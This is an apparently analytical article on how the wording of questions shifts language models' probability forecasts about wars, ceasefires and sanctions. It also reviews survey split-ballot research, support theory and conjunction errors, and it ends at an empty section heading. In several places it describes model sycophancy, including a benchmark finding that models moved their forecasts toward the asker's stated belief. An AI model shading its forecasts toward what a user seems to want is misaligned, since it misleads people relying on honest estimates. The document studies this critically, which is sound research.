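# How question framing steers language model forecasts on contested geopolitical outcomes

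## Forecasts, framing and the premises a question can carry

Framing dependence is a change in a forecast when the wording of the question changes but the event and the evidence do not. Here the forecasters are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the events are wars, invasions, ceasefires and sanctions deals. People who ask about such events often already have a view, and their questions reflect it. In *FramingQA*, a test of models on legal, medical, financial and robotics tasks, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) note that both experts and laypeople frequently build incomplete or misleading assumptions into their questions. If a model's probability moves with the assumption, the forecast partly reflects the asker's own opinion.

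### What a forecast is and how to grade it

A forecast is a probability given to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both predict that it will happen, but with very different confidence. Most framing effects would be invisible in yes/no predictions, because a shift from 0.20 to 0.35, for example, leaves the prediction at "no".

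Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle whether the event happened. An invented example is the question "Will A and B sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?", where A and B are countries at war. Under usable criteria, the answer might be yes only if both governments sign a written document by midnight UTC on that date committing them to stop all attacks. A one-sided truce, a humanitarian pause or an unsigned announcement would not count. Without rules like these, two people can give different probabilities only because they define "ceasefire" differently.

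The Brier score grades forecasts once the outcomes are known. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.30 for a ceasefire scores 0.09 if none comes and 0.49 if one does. Answering 0.50 to every question scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, and the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, explains that a forecaster can do best on average under such a rule only by stating a sincere belief. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². No forecaster can reduce p(1 − p), but (f − p)² grows with the error in the forecast, so a forecast that is off by 0.10 adds 0.01 to the score on average.

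The score also does not depend on whether the event is phrased positively or negatively. A forecast of 0.30 for a ceasefire scores the same as a forecast of 0.70 for no ceasefire, so the grading gives forecasters no reason to answer the two versions inconsistently.

A low average score does not always show skill. On a set of questions where 5% of the events happen, someone who answers 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* scores models on 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the betting exchange Polymarket, and for this reason it compares them with a base-rate forecast as well as with each other.

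### What makes a geopolitical outcome contested

Informed people may disagree about what is already happening. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, as well as where it would lead. Better data has not removed the problem. Polymarket settles some bets on the war in Ukraine using a map of the front line kept by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation. 404 Media reported that in mid-November 2025 someone edited the map to show a fake Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad. The edit coincided with the settling of a bet, and the advance then disappeared from the map. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute apologised for an unauthorised edit and added that even the authorised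 map does not follow the battlefield in real time, since staff revise it during the day.

The same word can also refer to different events in different questions. Polymarket ran at least two contracts on whether Russia would "capture" Myrnohrad in November. The contract that ended on 15 November required only part of one street intersection to turn red on the map, according to the rules reproduced by the market-tracking site Struct. The contract that ended on 30 November required the entire municipality to turn red. A forecaster could reasonably give these two events very different probabilities even if the deadlines were the same.

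A similar dispute arose over the word "invasion" in January 2026, after US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro from his compound in Caracas. According to Quartz, Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion because its contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on the question, and some accused the company of redefining the word after the fact.

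The closest real parallel to the invented ceasefire question is a set of contracts on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran. The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* explains why traders on both sides thought they had won in June 2026. Pakistan's prime minister had announced an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts", but the terms that emerged covered 60 days and left Iran's nuclear programme for later talks. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that, two days after the deadline, President Trump said the United States would go back to dropping bombs if he did not like the memorandum. The crypto token holders who arbitrate Polymarket's disputes voted "yes" anyway. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reported mutual attacks after the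 date on which the vote had deemed a permanent agreement to exist. A model that gave a probability of 0.10 in May would have scored badly on this contract, but it may not have been wrong about the war.

Finally, there are few comparable cases. A and B have perhaps fought once before, the list of similar wars is short, and reasonable forecasters can choose different lists. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds, notes that calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen) on questions overall does not carry over well to rare events, so a good record elsewhere is of limited help. This is a guess rather than a finding, but where the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities, wording can probably move an answer from one end of the range to the other without making it look absurd.

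### Five ways to put a premise into a question

An embedded premise is any claim or lean about the outcome that a question contains. A premise can be added to the ceasefire question in at least five ways, and every row below keeps the original resolution criteria.

| Kind of premise | The question, reworded |
| --- | --- |
| Event or opposite | "Will A and B fail to sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" |
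| Presupposition | "Now that A's offensive has collapsed, will A and B sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" |
| Stated belief | "I'm sure they will settle. Will A and B sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" |
| Condition | "If a third country agrees by March to send peacekeepers, will A and B sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" |
| One-sided text | Three articles about progress at the talks and none about the fighting, then the original question |

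The opposite question asks for the probability that the event does not happen, under the same resolution criteria. The original question is loaded too, though less obviously, because it names the signing and not the alternative. Kim and colleagues could not write a neutral yes/no question for their test, since a yes/no question has to name one of the two options. They used multiple-choice questions as their neutral reference instead.

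A presupposition is a claim included in a question as if it were already established. A question that begins "Now that A's offensive has collapsed" puts the collapse in a subordinate clause, where a reader is less likely to check it. A stated belief, such as "I think A's offensive has collapsed," is easier to notice, and it directly describes only the asker's view, not the war.

Real prompts mix these. "With A's army falling apart I can't see this lasting, so how likely is a ceasefire by June?" contains a presupposition and a belief, and it also omits the word "sign", the year and the resolution criteria found in the plain version. If a model answers 0.45 to that and 0.25 to the plain version, nobody can tell which differences raised the forecast, so an experiment has to change one thing at a time.

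### Which changes should move the forecast

Some rewordings should change the forecast because they change the event. Replacing "sign a ceasefire" with "stop fighting" does this, since fighting can end without a signed agreement, and so does moving the deadline to December. With contested terms, a rewording can change the event by accident, so a test of framing has to hold the resolution criteria fixed and show them to the model each time.

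A real condition should also change the forecast. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose a model gives a 0.25 chance that a third country agrees to send peacekeepers, a 0.60 chance of a ceasefire if the country agrees, and a 0.12 chance if it does not. The unconditional forecast of a ceasefire is then 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.24, so it is consistent for the model to answer 0.60 to the conditional question and 0.24 to the unconditional one.

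A question can mislead when it states a condition as a fact. "Once the peacekeepers are in place, will A and B sign?" is likely to get the answer 0.60, but that figure assumes the peacekeepers are in place, which has a one-in-four chance of happening. An asker who reads 0.60 as the overall chance of a ceasefire overstates it by a factor of two and a half.

A conditional forecast does not show what causes what. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that a party may be likelier to win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory would be weak evidence about its policies. Similarly, peacekeepers may come forward mainly when both sides are already close to signing an agreement. Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse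 on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement. The institute's finding concerns conditional forecasts in general, not geopolitical ones specifically.

New evidence should move a forecast, and a user's stated belief can be evidence, which makes justified updating harder to distinguish from sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards what the asker seems to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. "I am on A's negotiating team and we initialled the text this morning" deserves a large update if the model has reason to believe it, while "I'm sure they will settle" deserves very little. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which studies factual claims and not forecasts, argues that updating on what a user says is not in itself undesirable, but that an unsupported assertion should not receive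 more weight than it warrants.

Bayes' rule shows how much an asker's opinion should move a forecast. Suppose the forecast for a ceasefire starts at 0.24, and people say "I'm sure they will settle" 1.1 times as often when a ceasefire follows as when none does. The remark should then raise the forecast to about 0.26. To justify 0.40, the remark would have to be more than twice as common when a ceasefire follows, and an anonymous opinion is unlikely to be that informative. *CheatBench* (2026) found that models shifted their forecasts towards the asker's stated belief or disbelief on long-range questions, such as whether a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will win approval by 2040.

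One-sided text is the most awkward case. A forecaster who reads three accurate articles about the talks for the first time should take their information into account. But the choice of articles carries little or no information about the war, so a careful reader would ask what the missing ones said. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which tests models on real events after their training data ends, found that added news improved forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others. The problems included giving too much weight to rumours and recent events, and "definition drift", where the model moves away from the event that the question defines.

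### Midpoint and swing

This difficulty does not arise with a pair of questions about an event and its opposite. Both questions have the same criteria and evidence, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Any other total is inconsistent, whatever the truth about the war.

Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "Will A and B sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" and 0.82 to the opposite question. The answer to the opposite question implies 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 for a ceasefire. The midpoint is the average of the direct forecast and the implied one:

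midpoint = (0.30 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.24

The swing is half the difference between them:

swing = (0.30 − 0.18) / 2 = +0.06

The model's forecast is 0.24 plus or minus 0.06, depending on which outcome the question names. A positive swing means that the model gives an outcome more probability when the question names it. We would expect this from acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. A negative swing means the reverse. For example, answers of 0.20 and 0.70 imply ceasefire probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, which give a midpoint of 0.25 and a swing of −0.05.

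The average Brier score for the two wordings is worse than the midpoint's score by exactly the square of the swing, which is the distance from each forecast to the midpoint. If no ceasefire comes, the forecasts of 0.30 and 0.18 score 0.0900 and 0.0324, which average 0.0612. The midpoint, 0.24, scores 0.0576, so the difference is 0.0036, or 0.06². Small swings therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, though the difference between 0.18 and 0.30 may matter a good deal to a reader deciding whether to evacuate staff.

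The swing can never exceed the midpoint, so it is always small for rare events. Answers of 0.05 and 0.99 give a midpoint of 0.03 and a swing of only +0.02, yet the direct forecast is five times the implied one. A swing of zero also does not rule out other kinds of framing dependence. If an asker's confidence pushes the direct forecast up to 0.40 and the opposite forecast down to 0.60, the two still add up to 1, so the swing is zero, but the midpoint has risen from 0.24 to 0.40. Detecting this shift requires comparing midpoints with and without the asker's stated belief.

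### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters are about level with the best people on neutrally written questions. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare automated forecasters ("bots") with professionals. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

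These points are Metaculus peer scores, not Brier points. Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and multiplies the difference between forecasters by 100. On a yes/no question, 0.26 points is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a probability of 0.6016 and giving it 0.6000.

The other main benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute notes that its human forecasts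 date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on extrapolation.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made that objection forcefully. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake, but its complaint about the questions is relevant here. It said that many were about things like World Cup goals or July temperatures, and that few resembled the novel geopolitical problems, with little data, that its clients bring. It also noted that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It cited the large lead of Metaculus's professionals too, but the spring and summer results have weakened that argument. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who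 works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted AI forecasters a year earlier, now thinks they are close to top human performance, but likens recent tournaments to "exhibition results".

In each of these contests, every forecaster gets the same question in the same wording, and the people who write the questions work hard to keep opinion out of them. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots also includes background, resolution criteria, fine print, a news summary, today's date and a statement that the criteria have not yet been met. The model must then describe the status quo, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes" before it gives a probability. Someone typing into a chatbot about A's crumbling army supplies none of this. They will often be using a general-purpose model, and Alexander puts those about six months behind the specialised systems.

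A better forecaster might also be steadier, since a model that reasons carefully from base rates has less need to rely on a question's phrasing. Tournament scores cannot confirm this, because a system could earn an excellent Brier score on neutral questions and still swing by 0.12 on every one if asked the opposite question. By the square rule, a swing of that size adds about 0.014 to the Brier score. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the score on ForecastBench improved by 0.015, from 0.117 to 0.102, between a model released in October 2024 and one run a year later.

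Outside forecasting, Kim and colleagues tested nine open models on questions whose phrasing changed while the facts stayed fixed. They found that a model could have strong average accuracy yet almost never answer every version of the same question correctly.

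## What wording does to people's answers and forecasts

Survey researchers have compared answers to differently worded questions since at least 1941. They have found that wording changes people's answers, and their long debate over why has produced explanations that may also apply to forecasters. Most of their questions ask for opinions, which cannot be checked against an outcome, so the results cannot show whether one wording makes people more accurate than another. Psychologists later ran similar tests on probability estimates, and a few of those tests concerned wars and diplomatic crises.

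### Split-ballot experiments

A split-ballot experiment gives randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same question. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the wording. Each respondent sees only one version, because someone who saw both might notice how they are related and adjust one answer to fit the other. However, the experiment measures only the average effect of the wording and cannot identify the people whose answers would have changed.

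The method also requires a large sample. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) asked 1,107 American adults in March about the use of military force, using one wording for half of them and another for the rest. Two groups of about 550 can easily differ by five or six percentage points by chance, so a poll of this size would miss many small wording effects.

Donald Rugg published the best-known split ballot in 1941. According to CBS News, a randomly selected half of the sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Far more people said no to "allow" than said yes to "forbid", according to Macmillan's textbook exercise *It Depends How You Ask*, even though the two answers amount to the same thing. Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more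 apparent.

Acquiescence cannot explain this result. People who tend to say yes would agree both to allowing the speeches and to forbidding them, so support for a ban would look stronger when the question used "forbid", but Rugg found it weaker. The harshness of the verb outweighed any tendency to agree among his respondents.

Forecasting questions can have the same problem. "Will the talks collapse?" isn't the exact opposite of "Will the talks succeed?", because "collapse" suggests a sudden public failure, and talks can also drag on without result. Even "fail to sign" suggests that somebody was trying to sign. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of asking about the opposite outcome should probably use the plainest negation available, such as "not sign", so that the measurement doesn't include the effect of a stronger verb.

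### Agreeing with a statement and with its reverse

To measure acquiescence, researchers can give one group a statement and another group its reverse. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who agree with the statement would equal the share who disagree with the reverse. The first share is usually larger, by about ten percentage points according to a common estimate. In an invented example, 56% of one group agree that a government should keep talking to its enemy during a war, but only 46% of the other group disagree that it should stop talking. In the terms introduced for forecasts, the midpoint is 51% and the swing is +5 points.

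Another test compares an agree-disagree statement with a forced choice, where the respondent picks one of two opposed views. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, treated this as a decision every survey designer has to make, and ran experiments on such decisions. They later reported a split ballot from the 1974 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One version asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about women's participation in politics, and the other offered a balanced choice. The form of the question changed the answers. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) found that the effect generally recurred in 1982 and did not depend on the year.

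A wording effect that stays stable over time causes less trouble than one that varies. Anyone tracking opinion on women in politics over those eight years could have used either wording, as long as they kept to it. Similarly, someone who asks a forecaster the same loaded question every week may get a forecast that is too high or too low each time but still learn which way it is moving.

In 2019, Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose the best way to ensure peace. *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* reports that 73% chose good diplomacy and 26% chose military strength. In 2007, Pew had instead asked whether people agreed or disagreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. *Say Military Strength Ensures Peace* reports that 49% agreed.

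The surveys were conducted twelve years apart, so the 23-point gap between these figures can't all be attributed to the question format. Agreement fell from 62% to 49% between 2002 and 2007, and opinion could have moved as far again by 2019. But the format probably accounts for some of the gap, because someone who values both armies and ambassadors can agree with a statement that praises armies, while a forced choice makes that person rank the two.

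Neither Pew question is a forecast, nor are the questions that Hill and Roberts (2023) examined in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. They reviewed 60 published articles on what predicts false beliefs, 28 of which used survey questions about a false or conspiratorial statement, such as the rumour that Barack Obama was born abroad. All but one of the 28 used an agree-disagree, yes-no or true-false format. If researchers treat "yes" as belief in the rumour, they also count people who say yes out of habit as believers.

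The error is proportionally worst for rare beliefs. Suppose that 10% of people believe a rumour and a tenth of the others say yes to anything. A survey would then find that 19% believe it, almost double the true figure. If 50% believed it, the survey would find 55%. A similar tendency in a forecaster could distort forecasts most on questions about unlikely events.

### Politeness, low effort and personality

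People may agree with a statement out of politeness, because disagreeing can feel like contradicting the interviewer who read it out. If politeness is the main cause, acquiescence should shrink when respondents fill in a form alone and grow when the person asking has higher status than they do.

The low-effort explanation is that respondents agree with statements because answering carefully takes work. They have to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to the available options. Many joined the survey almost automatically and have little reason to do this well. Respondents in a hurry can look for a reason to agree and stop once they find one, and most statements have at least one. If this explanation is right, acquiescence should be more common on hard questions and towards the end of long questionnaires.

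A variant of this explanation holds that people agree mostly when they have no opinion of their own. Few people have already estimated the chance of a ceasefire by next June, so if the variant is right, their answers to a probability question about a distant war should be especially easy to influence.

Acquiescence may also be a stable trait, which Hill and Roberts say personality, education or life experience may drive. This creates a second problem for research on false beliefs. If people with less schooling say yes more often, they will appear to believe more rumours in a yes-no survey, even if schooling has no effect on belief. If acquiescence is a trait, the same people should agree across unrelated topics, whereas acquiescence caused by low effort should vary with the difficulty of the question.

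These explanations are compatible, and a polite, tired and generally agreeable respondent satisfies all of them.

### Balanced pairs and forced choice

Researchers can use the standard remedies without knowing the cause. With balanced pairs, the survey includes both a statement and its reverse, and the researcher scores agreement with the reverse as disagreement with the original. Averaging the two scores gives the midpoint, 51% in the invented example above, and cancels out a constant push towards "yes".

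Balancing corrects the group average better than it corrects individual scores. Someone who agrees with both statements gets a score in the middle of the scale, as does someone with moderate views. The method also assumes that the two statements are equally strong. Rugg's result shows how easily that assumption fails, since people do not treat the apparent opposites "allow" and "forbid" as equally strong.

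Forced choice removes the option of agreeing and puts the competing view in front of people, but it has side effects. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982), a review presented to the Royal Statistical Society, covers the order of the alternatives and the offer of a middle alternative as separate influences on the answers. A designer who switches to forced choice therefore has to vary the order and decide whether to allow "both" or "neither".

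A third approach is to ask about the quantity itself, such as how often people feel sad rather than whether they agree that they often feel sad. "What is the probability that A and B will sign?" already does this and should attract less acquiescence than "Do you agree that A and B will sign?", though it still names only one outcome.

### Adding a cause makes an event seem likelier

Psychologists have also found that wording has large effects on the numerical probabilities people give, including professionals. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The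 other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. Poland had been under martial law since the previous December, so an invasion was a real concern.

The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because every future that contains an invasion and a break in relations also contains a break in relations. This is an example of the conjunction rule, which states that A and B together can never be more probable than B alone. The forecasters nevertheless gave the longer description more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The same design produced smaller violations on two other subjects, one of which used students instead of forecasters.

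| Event in 1983 | Cause added in the other version | Who judged it | Event alone | Cause and event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

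These figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average. Participants chose from nine categories that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The Polish question is an actual geopolitical forecast, and this is one of the clearest experiments on how wording affects such forecasts. The gap is only a third of a percentage point, which would barely change the Brier score, but the ratio may matter more for an event this rare.

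Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely, and people anchor on that higher probability when they answer. In the peacekeeping example from the previous section, the chance of a ceasefire was 0.60 if the third country agreed to send troops and 0.24 overall. The chance that the country would agree and a ceasefire would follow was 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. A forecaster who starts from 0.60 and adjusts downwards may stop well above 0.15, and even above 0.24.

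Researchers tested the importance of the causal link with a health survey question rather than a forecast. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly judged it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question assigned the two facts to two unrelated men, so that age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

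Some causes raise the estimate more than others. In similar problems about crimes, Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive tended to make an act seem more likely if the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. They think this is why the oil effect was small, since a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. Adding an obvious cause to a geopolitical question may therefore raise the estimate only a little, while adding an ingenious and plausible story, of the kind professional scenario writers specialise in, could raise it a lot.

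Success is also easier to imagine than failure. A peace agreement may need five steps, and if each has a 0.85 chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing all five is about 0.44. The agreement will probably not happen, even though every step looks likely. Failure can come at any of the five steps, so there is no single story of it to imagine.

One objection to the Istanbul result is that the forecasters did not contradict themselves, because none of them judged both events. Those who read about an invasion of Poland may have assumed that the organisers had a reason to mention it, and the other group might also have given a higher estimate if it had received the same hint. The experiment cannot rule this out. The health survey result is harder to explain this way, because each student compared the two statements directly. In a version that asked for percentages, 65% of 147 students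 gave a strictly higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for all men who had had heart attacks.

Newer data suggest that the error is also common in political forecasting. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. In 58.5% of their judgments about pairs of results, people rated the pair as more probable than at least one of its parts. For example, they might give Biden a better chance of winning both Ohio and Michigan than of winning Ohio. The forecasts were about elections rather than conflict, and the instructions asked for first impressions, so a careful analyst might do better.

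### Support theory

The conjunction effect involves two different events, even though logic fixes which of them is the more probable. Support theory covers the purer case in which the event stays the same and only its description changes. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of hypothesis A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total:

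P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. If "A and B sign a ceasefire" has support 3 and "they do not sign" has support 9, the judged probability of a ceasefire is 3/12, or 0.25.

The theory's main prediction is that people will judge an event more probable when its general description is unpacked, meaning replaced with a list of the ways it could come true. Brenner and Koehler call a description that lists its components an explicit disjunction, such as "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes", and one that does not an implicit disjunction, such as "natural causes". Both examples cover the same deaths, but people give the explicit version a higher probability. The list may remind them of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw their attention to ones they had underrated.

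In the ceasefire example, "they sign a ceasefire through UN mediation, through a neighbouring state, in direct talks or in some other way" might have a support of 4, which raises the probability to 4/13, or 0.31. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability, again without any change in the war itself. If the question lists a new offensive, a change of government and a dispute over prisoners as ways for the talks to fail, the support for "they do not sign" might rise to 12, and the probability of a ceasefire falls to 3/15, or 0.20.

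Part of this increase could be reasonable, because a listener may take the list as a sign that the person asking considers those possibilities important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by choosing the question at random. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about which answers the researchers considered important, but the average percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

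Support theory also predicts that the probabilities for two opposite questions add up to exactly 1, because swapping A and B in the formula gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). If the descriptions keep the same support whichever one the question names, the swing is zero. Framing can still move the forecast, but only by changing the support for one of the descriptions, for example through unpacking.

Later experiments cast doubt on that prediction. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that judgments of an event and its opposite can add up to more than 1 or less than 1. They revised the formula to allow for people treating the hypothesis in the question differently from the one in the background. Suppose that being named in the question multiplies a hypothesis's support by 1.5. The direct forecast of a ceasefire is then 4.5/13.5, or 0.33. The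 opposite question gives 13.5/16.5, or 0.82, which implies 0.18 for a ceasefire. The swing is about +0.08. A multiplier below 1 would give a negative swing.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski challenged the unpacking effect by comparing packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events and varying how typical the listed examples were. Their results did not match support theory's prediction. They assume that people interpret a category in terms of its typical members, so listing typical examples would add little that people had not already thought of. If they are right, a forecast about a war may depend on whether the question lists usual or strange routes to a ceasefire, and adding detail will not always raise the forecast.

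In the election data, people judged the probabilities of the four possible combinations of results in two states, one of which was practically certain to happen. The four probabilities should add up to 1, but Imannezhad and colleagues report that the totals differed from 1 by 1.25 on average. A total can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so many of the totals must have been far above 1. This fits the theory's prediction that when people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities add up to too much.

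For a single state, support theory predicts that the chances of a Trump win and a Biden win will add up to 1. People's answers missed that total by an average of 0.248, a swing of 0.124 in either direction, although they answered both questions in the same block. Because people varied so much, the square rule implies that this worsens the Brier score by at least 0.03, about twice language models' yearly improvement on ForecastBench described in the previous section.

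### Asking experts about war from both sides

There are few wording experiments on expert judgments of war and peace. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Researchers can ask how inevitable a peaceful ending was at a given point in the crisis, or how likely the alternatives were, including those that ended in war. The two answers should add up to 1 if they concern the same point.

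A question about inevitability leads experts to think of reasons why peace had to follow, such as the fear of nuclear war on both sides, while a question about alternatives leads them to think of ways the crisis could have escalated. Tetlock and Lebow found that many experts could surprise themselves when they worked through particular what-if scenarios. But the more effort they put into exploring such scenarios, the greater the risk that they gave too much probability to too many of them, as support theory would predict from unpacking.

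Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A firm theory may protect a forecaster from framing, but it would do so equally well if the theory were wrong. The experts were also judging a past crisis that they knew had ended peacefully. Hindsight makes a known outcome look more inevitable than it did at the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forecasts.

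In *Are risk assessments of a terrorist attack coherent?*, the psychologist David Mandel (2005) examined judgments of the probability that an attack would occur and the probability that none would. Such security questions are a natural place to look for framing dependence because an attack is more vivid than its absence.

Mandel's *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* suggests an explanation for inconsistent totals that does not depend on how vivid the outcome is. People may be committing the "inverse fallacy", which means confusing the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. For example, suppose secret talks precede 70% of ceasefires and also take place in 50% of the periods that end without one. Someone who makes this mistake while talks are under way would put the chance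 of a ceasefire at 0.70 and the chance of no ceasefire at 0.50. The total is 1.20, and the swing is +0.10.

When evidence is rare under both hypotheses, the same mistake gives a total below 1 and a negative swing. So the inverse fallacy, unlike acquiescence, predicts that the direction of the swing will change from question to question. The paper notes that an earlier experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel had an average total of 0.916, a swing of about −0.04. That experiment used problems with supplied statistics instead of real forecasts, but it is still a useful warning because acquiescence would have pushed the total above 1.

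### Which explanations could apply to a language model

A model cannot agree out of politeness as people do, because it has no standing with the interviewer to protect. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters like agreement, training can teach a model to agree anyway. Agreement learned this way should depend mostly on what the asker seems to believe, which would make it sycophancy, and a neutral question that merely names one outcome should cause less of it.

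A model also does not get bored or tired, so the low-effort explanation of acquiescence cannot rely on fatigue. It could still rely on lack of deliberation, because some systems answer immediately, with no room to set out the reasons on the other side, while others reason at length first. If lack of deliberation causes acquiescence, the same model should show less of it when it reasons before giving a number.

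Differences in personality and schooling explain why some people in a sample agree more than others. A single model has no equivalent differences, though models from different developers may well have different tendencies. A thousand answers from one model are therefore more like a thousand answers from one person than a poll of a thousand people. They reduce the random error for that model but don't show how other models would answer.

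Explanations based on language are the easiest to extend from people to models. Models learn from text that people wrote, in which "forbid" appears in different contexts from "not allow", and "collapse" from "not succeed". If people do not treat such pairs as exact equivalents, there is no reason to expect a model to. Unpacking could also work on models, although they do not forget possibilities as people do. The words in a prompt affect what a model writes next, so listing routes to a ceasefire makes the model more likely to discuss them in its reasoning.

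Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, for the conjunction effect by giving it the same 78 election questions as their human participants. They ran it 553 times, each time with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant in the prompt. The effect was weaker in GPT-5 than in people. The model rated a pair of results as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. It almost never rated the pair as more likely than both parts, which people did in more than a third of their errors.

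The election was five years in the past, so the model's answers were not true forecasts. The researchers told it to answer as if the result were unknown, but they acknowledge that it may not be able to do so. On average, it rated Trump's chance of winning Georgia about 10 points higher than Biden's, although Biden won the state, which suggests that it was not simply recalling the result.

People who often broke the conjunction rule were no more likely than others to break the matching rule for "or", under which "A or B" can never be less probable than A. But across the GPT-5 runs, the two error rates had a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that one mechanism causes both errors. However, the runs used two different sets of states, and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates, so part of the correlation may only reflect which states a run asked about.

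The test may also have made consistency easier than it is in ordinary use. GPT-5 could see its last seven questions and answers, while the forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version of each question. Tversky and Kahneman found that people can recognise the conjunction rule when it is spelled out. When 88 students read two written arguments about a problem involving rolls of a die, 76% picked the correct one. A model that knows the rule still cannot apply it across two separate conversations, because it cannot see in one the answer it gave in the other.

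## Asking a model for an event and for its opposite

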